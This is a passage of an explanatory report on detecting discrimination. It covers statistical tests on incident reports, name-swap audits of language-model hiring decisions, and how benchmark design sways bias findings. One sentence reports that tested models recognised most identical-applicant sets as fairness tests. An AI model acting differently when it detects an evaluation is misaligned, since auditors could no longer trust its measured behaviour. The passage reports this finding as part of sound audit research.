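$$\frac{q_G}{p_G} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid G)}{P(\text{report})} = \frac{\text{reports per harm in } G}{\text{reports per harm overall}} \times \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid G)}{P(\text{harm})}$$

The first equality follows from Bayes' rule. The second holds because a group's reporting rate is its rate of harm times its number of reports per harm. The last fraction is the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the population average.

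Now suppose the test has established that $q_G/p_G$ is at least $\beta$, and that the group's reports per harm are at most $b$ times the average. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{relative risk} \geq \frac{\beta}{b}$$

In an example from Dai, Gradu and colleagues, a group is overrepresented among the reports by a factor of at least 1.75, and no group's reports per harm exceed the average by more than 25%. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

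The number of reports per harm includes mistaken reports, so $b$ has to allow for groups that complain more often without having been harmed. The administrator has to assume a value for $b$, and the reports can't confirm it. In the earlier example of ten reports, a campaign that made one group report five times as readily would give a $b$ of about 3.6, which would exactly cancel the group's expected overrepresentation.

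### A trial on vaccine reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried their method on real reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis in young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, used government figures on who had been vaccinated as the reference population, and went through the reports in the order they arrived.

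With $\beta = 2$, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Raising $\beta$ to 3 delayed the flag for the young men only until the 80th report, on April 5. The order of the reports had some influence. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged a group by the 100th report in about 80 of the shuffles.

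The researchers justified $\beta = 2$ with a second formula, which gives a minimum for the group's actual rate of harm instead of its relative risk:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid G) \geq \frac{\beta - f}{t - f}$$

Here $t$ and $f$ are the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of the group send in reports, each divided by the population's average reporting rate, and $t$ must be larger than $f$. The researchers assumed that $f$ was at most 2 for every group. If a group is overrepresented by a factor of more than 2, then some of the reported harm is real.

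The researchers in this trial knew from hindsight which illness to look for and which groups it affected, although case reports in early 2021 might have led an administrator to check for myocarditis anyway. Vaccine reports are also unusually good data, because doctors diagnose the illness and the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to report some cases. A person who suspects a hiring tool of bias has no comparable diagnosis.

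### A trial on simulated mortgage complaints

The other, harder trial used US mortgage records from 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Dai, Gradu and colleagues selected applications made to three of the largest lenders and defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning debts that were low compared with income. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age.

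The records contained no complaints, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with the healthiest finances had a 90% chance of complaining and those with the worst had a 10% chance. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, the chances from the first were reversed. The table shows how many complaints it took, on average over 100 random orderings, for the betting test to flag its first group.

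| Threshold β | Healthiest complain most | Everyone refused complains | Least healthy complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of complaints needed to trigger an alarm by a factor of 11 to 26. In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test still hadn't raised an alarm after 40,000 complaints. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which their method allows without collecting a new set of reports.

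The groups flagged first did suffer more of the harm being tested. Their average relative risk was between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on the threshold and on who complained. The formula could not have guaranteed this. The largest true value of $b$ was 1.4 when the healthiest applicants complained most, 2.3 when everyone complained and 2.7 when the least healthy complained most. With $\beta = 1.8$ and $b = 2.7$, the guaranteed minimum is 0.67, so a flagged group could suffer a third less harm than average. The test did better than its guarantee on this dataset, but an administrator without the full records could not know that.

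This can go wrong with a quicker test based on an approximation that is reliable only for large samples. When $\beta = 1.6$ and the least healthy applicants complained most, the test needed only 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

The trial's definition of harm can also produce a disparity without any difference in treatment, because it counts refusals of financially healthy applicants as a share of all applicants in a group. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of healthy applicants from every group, but 80% of one group's applicants are healthy, compared with 50% overall. Refused healthy applicants then make up 8% of that group and 5% of all applicants, a relative risk of 1.6. An administrator could avoid this by limiting both the reports and the reference population to healthy applicants.

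### When the assumptions fail

**People may not know that they were harmed.** A refused borrower knows about the refusal, and the mortgage trial didn't require anyone to know the reason for it. But if an algorithm never shows someone a job advert, that person has nothing to report. If a group suffers twice the average harm but reports each harm half as often as average, its share of reports will look normal.

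**Groups have different reporting habits.** Language, free time, trust in the administrator and fear of retaliation could affect who complains. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest checking a subset of reports to learn more about these differences. That would reveal mistaken reports but not people who were harmed and didn't report it. To find them, the administrator would have to contact a random sample of the reference population and establish who was harmed. This survey would measure each group's rate of harm directly, so the reports would be less necessary. But a single survey could still help the administrator interpret reports for years afterwards.

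**Small groups take longer to detect.** Suppose one group makes up 10% of the population and another makes up 1%, and each sends in four times its share of reports. With the gambler's moderate bet, $\beta = 2$ and 115 groups to test, the larger group would set off the alarm after about 100 reports and the smaller one after about 1,100. Some groups may be too small to test. The mortgage trial excluded groups that made up less than 0.1% of applicants.

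**The reference population may be wrong.** Suppose the administrator believes that a group makes up 10% of users, but the true figure is 15%. If the group sends in 17.5% of the reports, it appears to be overrepresented by a factor of 1.75, when the true factor is about 1.17. With $b = 1.25$, the guaranteed relative risk falls from 1.4 to 0.93, and the evidence of extra harm disappears. The vaccine trial also had to estimate part of its reference population, because the government published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined. The researchers multiplied the separate shares. If more young women than young men had been vaccinated at first, this method would have overstated young men's share of the population and made the test slower to flag them.

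For a chatbot, the administrator would also have to decide whether to count people or conversations. A group that uses the product twice as much has twice as many opportunities for something to go wrong.

### Whether any AI system has such a database

No widely used AI system appears to have a public system for collecting individual reports about it. Dai, Raji and colleagues, whose paper was last updated in June 2026, write that, to the best of their knowledge, such systems are "not currently in mainstream use" for AI. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't qualify because they list news events about many kinds of systems, so they have no reference population to compare with the people affected.

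Two projects are partial examples. Each gathered many experiences with one system, but neither was a standing public database for detecting discrimination. One hospital system collects clinicians' feedback on software that writes up medical appointments, and has used it to study the kinds of mistakes the software makes. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla ran RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that the problem was worst for non-English speakers.

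New rules don't fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A sample report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name and version and a box for discrimination or bias. These would let an administrator sort reports by system, but they would still need to know who else had used each system.

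The company that runs an AI system is in the best position to know who its users are, but it may prefer to ignore what the reports reveal. An outside organisation has more freedom to publish the results but usually can't find out who the users are. US mortgage lending is an exception, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes data on applicants' race, sex and age and also runs a complaints database. If it had the same details about the people who complain, it could try the test on real complaints.

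## Paired tests that change only the person's identity

In a paired test, researchers submit two invented applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compare the decisions. If one group does better over many pairs, and chance can't explain the gap, that sign must have caused it. Inventing the applicants also avoids a problem with complaints, which can't show how many people a system has harmed because an unknown number of them never complain.

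Economists used the method on human employers long before anyone tried it on AI. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

### How a paired test works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. Their audit illustrates most of the steps.

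1. Choose a decision. Each model had to say whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview, answering only "yes" or "no".

2. Write matched cases. The researchers took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex.

3. Vary the sign of identity. One applicant in each pair had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, from lists that earlier field experiments had used. Testers need many names for each group, because a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

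4. Randomise. Drawing the names at random stops any one name from always appearing with the strongest résumés or the easiest jobs.

5. Repeat. Testers need to know how often a decision changes when nothing in the application does. Gao and colleagues used the models' least random setting and treated the answers as fixed. But models can vary slightly even then, so Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, ran every combination of name, résumé and advert twice.

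6. Compare the rates. The result is the difference between the two groups' callback rates, with a 95% interval to show how much of it could be chance. Pairs that answer the same advert are not independent, so Gao and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole adverts.

Some testers add a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether male or female. Another gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score with either kind of name. Comparing only male and female names would have missed both effects.

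### Why small gaps need thousands of pairs

In most pairs, both applicants get the same answer, so any gap comes from the split pairs, where one applicant gets a yes and the other a no. The oldest model in the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, split 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. The applicant with the white name got the yes in 953 of these and the applicant with the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

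With only 100 pairs, the researchers could have expected about six split pairs, four of them favoring the white name. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in six tosses 34% of the time, so this result would have been no evidence of bias.

If $d$ is the share of pairs that split and $\delta$ is the true gap, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. The table uses two values of $d$ close to the shares for GPT-3.5-turbo (6%) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (15%).

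| True gap | Pairs needed if 6% split | Pairs needed if 15% split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 520 | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 points | 19,000 | 47,000 |

A reporter who swaps the names on 50 résumés and sees no difference has ruled out only a large gap. Small gaps can still matter. If a screener handles a million applications from the less favoured group, a gap of 1 percentage point means 10,000 fewer interviews for that group.

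### The human benchmark

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest experiment on human employers, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. For each company, they chose up to 125 entry-level jobs in different counties and sent four pairs of applications to each job, with one Black and one white name in every pair.

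Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, at about 23% compared with 25%. The gap varied a lot between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Identifying which companies discriminate is much harder than measuring the average gap. Each company received at most 1,000 applications. If every outcome were independent, the margin of error for a company's gap would be about 5 percentage points, more than twice the average gap. The real margin is probably smaller, because applications to the same job tend to succeed or fail together. Kline and colleagues therefore used the spread of gaps across all 108 companies to judge which gaps were probably real. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants,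 and expected about one of those to be wrongly included.

Within the 23 companies, employers discriminated against Black names in at least 20% of the jobs. For a typical company in the group, that means jobs in at least 25 counties, so one prejudiced manager can't explain the results. This is systemic discrimination in the sense of a pattern in one organisation, although the experiment measured only direct discrimination. Kline and colleagues think it unclear whether such statistics alone could win a disparate treatment case, but say the statistics could help regulators decide whom to investigate.

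Men and women had nearly equal contact rates on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did. An average gap of zero across many employers, or many AI models, can hide discrimination in both directions.

Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, so the way a company organises its hiring may matter.

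### Fourteen language models

The next table gives the results from Gao and colleagues in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers favour white names or men, and negative numbers favour Black names or women. The comparison of men and women used 48,048 pairs per model and left out Grok. (Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

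| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
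| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to +0.22) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | Not tested |
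| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Seven newer models clearly favoured Black names. Gemini and Grok also favoured Black names, but their gaps were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing 14 models. The other four had no detectable gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and then to no detectable gap in 2026.

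The results for men and women were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten of the other twelve models favoured women, and two had no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap as larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points, but it is about equal to the 2.1-point average that Kline and colleagues published. Even equal gaps can mean different things, because GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of applicants. It rejected Black names about a quarter more often than white names, whereas the human employers failed to contact them only about 3% more often. The disparity in callbacks was larger among the employers, who gave Black names 8% fewer than white names, compared with about 2% fewer from the model.

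All the racial gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest, with an impact ratio of about 0.93 for white names. Claude 3 Haiku would narrowly fail on gender, with yes rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from the training companies use to adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. This may be right, but their audit didn't vary that training and included only one model from 2023. The choice of model seems to matter as much as its age. Meta released its two Llama models four months apart, and only the smaller one had a clear racial gap.

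#### When the average gap is zero

A model can have no average gap and still change its answer when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b gave the two names different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. Only the applicant with the Black name got an interview in 1,421 of those pairs, and only the applicant with the white name did in 1,382, so the average gap was almost zero.

Some of these splits may be random, and others may be reactions to particular names for reasons unrelated to race. Testers could check by swapping one white name for another. If that splits just as many pairs, the model is inconsistent but isn't treating the two races differently.

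Nghiem and colleagues found a similar problem in summaries of résumés, which recruiters may read instead of the originals. They had GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models write nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of fact and one on how well the applicant suited the job. The average tone differed between racial and gender groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the facts were mostly stable. But for a small share of applicants, the wording of the evaluation changed noticeably with the name. These changes had no consistent direction, so an audit that compares only group averages would miss them. When a language model then made hiring judgments from the summaries, those judgments also became less stable.

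### Other hiring audits

In most other recent audits, the old preference for white names has also weakened or reversed. In Törnberg's name swaps, for example, Black names had an average advantage of 3 points. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details to the task produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants.

Two audits found little or no bias. One of them, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings. It found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with caste. But with so few résumés, a test needs many names on each to rule out gaps as small as most of those Gao and colleagues measured.

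In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking mattered about as much as the applicant's group.

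Keita and colleagues report that An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and that it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. A test that compares only all women with all men, or all Black names with all white names, could miss a penalty on Black men.

#### Interviews and pay

A model may be more likely to interview women and still suggest paying them less. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three versions of Llama 2 on 120 résumés. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women. The models are old, and the experiments come from a master's thesis finished in 2024.

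To study pay in more detail, Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral estimate a salary for each version, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions got estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and role, but racial gaps were much less consistent.

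But these pairs differed in wording as well as names and pronouns. Male versions used words like "decisive", and female versions used words like "empathetic". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the names and pronouns, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and gave some of the male names the female wording, and vice versa. This test covered only four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

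The wording typical of men raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% for three models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but for only one acting as the senior expert. GPT-4o-mini had no clear gap in either role when the wording was the same.

This makes the disagreement with Gao and colleagues smaller than it first looks. They found that GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews, which is compatible with a lower salary estimate that comes from the wording. The contrast remains for DeepSeek, since one version favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points and another, acting as the ordinary recruiter, estimated a salary 1.5% higher for a male name. An employer that uses a model for both tasks would need to test it on both.

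### What a name swap can't detect

A paired test measures only direct discrimination, so it would have missed the effect of Duke Power's diploma requirement.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, then had nine language models score how well each applicant fitted the job. An applicant counted as selected if the score reached the model's median. Even without names, the racial group with the lowest selection rate had an impact ratio below 0.8 for eight of the nine models, and the ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

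The models didn't receive the names on these applications, so swapping them would have changed nothing. But the gaps don't prove systemic discrimination. The groups may have differed in relevant qualifications, or the models may have picked up other clues to race in the text.

Picking the lowest of seven groups also makes the ratio look worse. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, which compared Native American with Asian applicants, was 0.77, with a margin of error of 0.07. Its ratio of Black to white selection rates was 0.96. The researchers had a commercial interest in the result because they work for Eightfold, whose hiring model they tested alongside the others and found to be the fairest.

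### The iterated audit

Bohren and colleagues designed the iterated audit to estimate how discrimination in one decision changes the applications that reach a later one, which an ordinary paired test does not measure. The audit tests two or more decisions in a chain, such as hiring for a first job and then a second. The published paper uses it in two experiments. The figures here come from the paper's October 2024 draft, which describes the same experiments.

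#### First jobs and second jobs

In their first experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent about 1,000 applications for jobs in the car industry, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gaps. They varied both the name and whether the applicant had worked in a similar job. Without experience, 25.6% of applications with white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. With experience, the rates were 31% and 27%.

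An ordinary paired test of experienced applicants would measure only the 4-point gap. But applicants need a first job to get experience, and employers discriminated most heavily against Black applicants who had none. To estimate how many would get that first job, the researchers counted local openings (the median was 8) and surveyed 107 hiring managers. The managers expected callbacks to lead to offers 55% of the time for applicants without experience and 71% of the time for those with it.

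As a simplified example of how these factors combine, suppose everyone starts without experience and applies for eight first jobs, each with an independent chance of success. White applicants have a 14.1% chance of an offer from each application (25.6% × 55%), so about 70% of them get at least one offer. Black applicants have a 7.3% chance from each application, so about 45% get at least one. Everyone then applies for one more job.

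| | White applicants | Black applicants | Black applicants if as many had experience as white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with experience | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| Chance of an offer in the second round | 19.7% | 12.7% | 15.6% |

The total gap in the second round is 7 points. It would shrink to 4 points if equal numbers of Black and white applicants had experience. Those 4 points are direct discrimination in the second round, and the other 3 are systemic discrimination that comes from the first round. Using a fuller method, Bohren and colleagues estimate that about half of total discrimination was systemic at the median number of openings.

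The systemic part of the discrimination depends on how many jobs are available. When there are very few, hardly anyone of either race gets experience, and when there are a great many, almost everyone eventually does, so discrimination in first jobs does the most lasting damage when the number of jobs is between these extremes.

The experiment was small compared with that of Kline and colleagues. The researchers estimated that experience narrowed the racial gap in callbacks by 8.3 points, but the standard error was 4.4, so the true effect could be close to zero. They also chose an industry with unusually large gaps, so the results can't be applied to employers in general.

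#### Recommendation letters

The second experiment covered jobs in science and technology. Bohren and colleagues gave a language model résumés that were identical except for a male or female name and had it write recommendation letters. The letters differed in the same ways that earlier research had found in letters written by people. For example, a man "independently spearheaded" projects, while a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software.

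The researchers then put together three sets of applications:

- Set A had male names and the letters written for men.
- Set B had female names and the same letters, with only the names and pronouns changed.
- Set C had female names and the letters written for women.

They showed these to 296 hiring managers, who each rated four applicants. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the ratings to match the managers with similar real candidates.

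Comparing A with B is an ordinary paired test, and it showed no significant difference in the likelihood of hiring or the suggested wage. Comparing B with C isolates the effect of the letters, and women with the letters written for women did worse on both measures. The managers suggested a wage 21% higher for applicants in set A than for those in set C, and nearly all of this difference came from the letters.

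The researchers also measured how much each letter emphasised qualities such as ability, leadership and independence, but these measures explained almost none of the gap. An auditor who checked the letters only for a list of suspicious words could therefore have missed a difference that affected the managers' decisions.

In this chain, the discrimination is direct when the language model writes the letters and systemic when the managers read them. A company that tested only its managers would find them fair, and testing only the letters would not show whether the wording kept anyone from getting a job. Even the iterated audit covers only the decisions that researchers include in the chain. Both experiments start with applicants who have equivalent résumés, so they leave out any discrimination at school or university that made real résumés unequal.

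## How much the design of a test decides its result

Auditors running a paired test make choices unrelated to the applicants, such as whether to ask for a rating or a ranking and whom to list first. If these choices can create a gap or hide one, two auditors could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. That might explain some of the disagreement between hiring audits.

### Ratings, rankings and the order of a list

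Vohra and Ravikiran tested this explanation. In Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid, language models favoured Black claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised Asian claimants when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for a similar reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. They also reworded the instructions and had the models answer through function calls, a structured format that other software can read.

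No verdict changed direction. The gap between Black and white job applicants differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, but the margin of error was 0.16, too wide to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. Extra data ruled out a ranking penalty of that size for Black job applicants, but not for borrowers or patients. Two rewordings changed the hiring gap by 0.01 and 0.02 points on the five-point scale, and using function calls made no detectable difference.

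The order of the list did matter. In a ranking of four, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance, so list order mattered about as much as race or sex.

An auditor who always listed the white applicant first would mistake this effect for a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided the problem by putting each race in each position equally often, but their smaller experiment on wording had a similar flaw. One new instruction seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names. However, the schedule that matched names to applications had given the Black names weaker ones. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with white names averaged 3.39.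 Comparing the same applications reduced the effect of the wording to 0.01 points.

Some test designs can't show whether a model discriminates. When four applicants had identical files and different names, the five models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how they treat race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on sets of applications of varying quality, in which each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. When asked what a request was for, the five models described 89% of the identical sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the varied ones.

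Questions about stereotypes seem more sensitive to test design than decisions about applicants. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. Each question was put in five equivalent wordings, and the answer varied across them for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement. Some of this variation was random, since asking the identical question three times changed the answer in 6.3% of cases, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings.

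The averages for each model were steadier, and different wordings mostly ranked the models in the same order. Changing the type of task changed the ranking more. The researchers turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, modelled on well-known bias tests. For 9 of the 28 pairs of models, the model that was less biased in one kind of task was more biased in another.

### Trick tests and realistic use

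Developers often compare models on bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of short questions. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) calls these "trick tests" because they use contrived situations that users rarely create. One test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word will be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her").

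The researchers checked whether scores on this test predicted bias in three longer tasks. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and short texts for people learning English. The tasks covered 40 jobs, half done mostly by men and half mostly by women, and the researchers scored the results in three ways:

- Neutrality is the average distance from an equal split between men and women.
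- Skew is the average lead of men over women, so leads in opposite directions cancel out.
- Stereotype is the average lead of whichever sex is more common in the job.

Suppose a model makes 90% of its engineers men and 90% of its nurses women. It scores 0.8 on both neutrality and stereotype, which indicates strong bias. Its skew is zero, so an auditor who reported only skew would call the model unbiased.

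Lum and colleagues could run the short test on seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). They correlated the models' ranking on the short test with their ranking in each realistic task, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The nine correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12.

A company that used the short test to choose the least biased of the seven models would have picked the wrong one in all nine comparisons. This is consistent with chance, since random picks would be right only once or twice on average and would all be wrong about a quarter of the time. Among the three Llama models, the short test identified the least biased one in three of nine comparisons, the number expected by chance.

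Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another either. This comparison also included GPT-4 and Mixtral, which the researchers had left out of the short test because they could not obtain the models' next-word probabilities. The average correlations between tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18, so a publisher that checked a model's bedtime stories for bias would have learned almost nothing about bias in the model's language exercises.

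The experiment could have missed a moderately useful short test, because with only seven models a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. It also covered only gender and jobs, and its realistic tasks used instructions written by the researchers instead of requests from real users. But developers need evidence that a benchmark predicts something before they rely on it, and Lum and colleagues found none.

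Later work on other models has similar findings. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The model that scored best on safety came fourth out of five on ethics, and the one that scored best on moral stories came last on safety. The capable models tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer stereotypes about gender and occupation, a difference that a single overall score hides.

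A test's result also depends on how it scores gender-neutral answers. In research described by University of Washington (2026), six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote about animal characters for children. Across 23,800 responses, 57% of the characters were gender-neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Lum and colleagues left out texts without gendered pronouns, and by that method about 95% of the remaining characters would be male. Someone who treated neutral characters as the ideal could instead report that the models avoided gender most of the time.

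To choose between these scores, testers need to say how an ideal model would behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 bias tests and found that 22% did not make this clear. One test asked models to fill in the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates" and counted a preference for some countries over others as bias, so a model that chose Somalia over Austria would count as biased even though Austria has no coast. Many of the tests assumed that a good model treats all groups identically. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues object that the same negative statement can do more harm to a group that people already stereotype.

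### Associations and decisions

The Google answer about being alone with an African associated Africans with danger. People who call it a symptom of discrimination are assuming that such associations also influence how a model screens applicants or assesses claims. Abdullah X (2026) tested that assumption in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, using Chilean surnames, some of which are closely linked to wealthy families in Santiago.

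The first part of the experiment measured associations by having eight models divide 100 points between possible backgrounds for a person with a given surname, such as more and less prestigious universities. Elite surnames got between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common surnames, and the difference was significant for seven of the eight models. Elite surnames are also rare, so the models might have linked any rare name with status. The experiment therefore included rare surnames with no elite connection, and elite surnames scored higher than these in all eight models.

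In the second part, the same models scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, once with an elite surname and once with a common one. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores for the two versions differed by only 0.01 points. For five models, the results ruled out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. For two others, the results were too uncertain to tell. Llama 4 Maverick scored applicants with elite names slightly higher, by 0.095 standard deviations, although it had one of the weakest associations.

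Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation is also of little use when the decisions show hardly any bias to predict. The stronger evidence is that several models had large associations but almost no effect on decisions.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, reached a more worrying conclusion using a test adapted from psychology, in which people sort words into categories. In their version, the model must attach one of two group labels to each word in a list. The score, as explained in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), adds the shares of stereotypical pairings in the two categories of words and subtracts 1. If a model attaches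 a woman's name to 3 of 7 family words and a man's name to 6 of 7 career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means every pairing is stereotypical.

GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on ordinary benchmarks. On one of them, it correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying it did not have enough information. But in an example Bai and colleagues give from the word test, it attached "white" to all eight positive words and "black" to all eight negative ones. An auditor could therefore have judged the same model biased or unbiased, depending on the test they chose.

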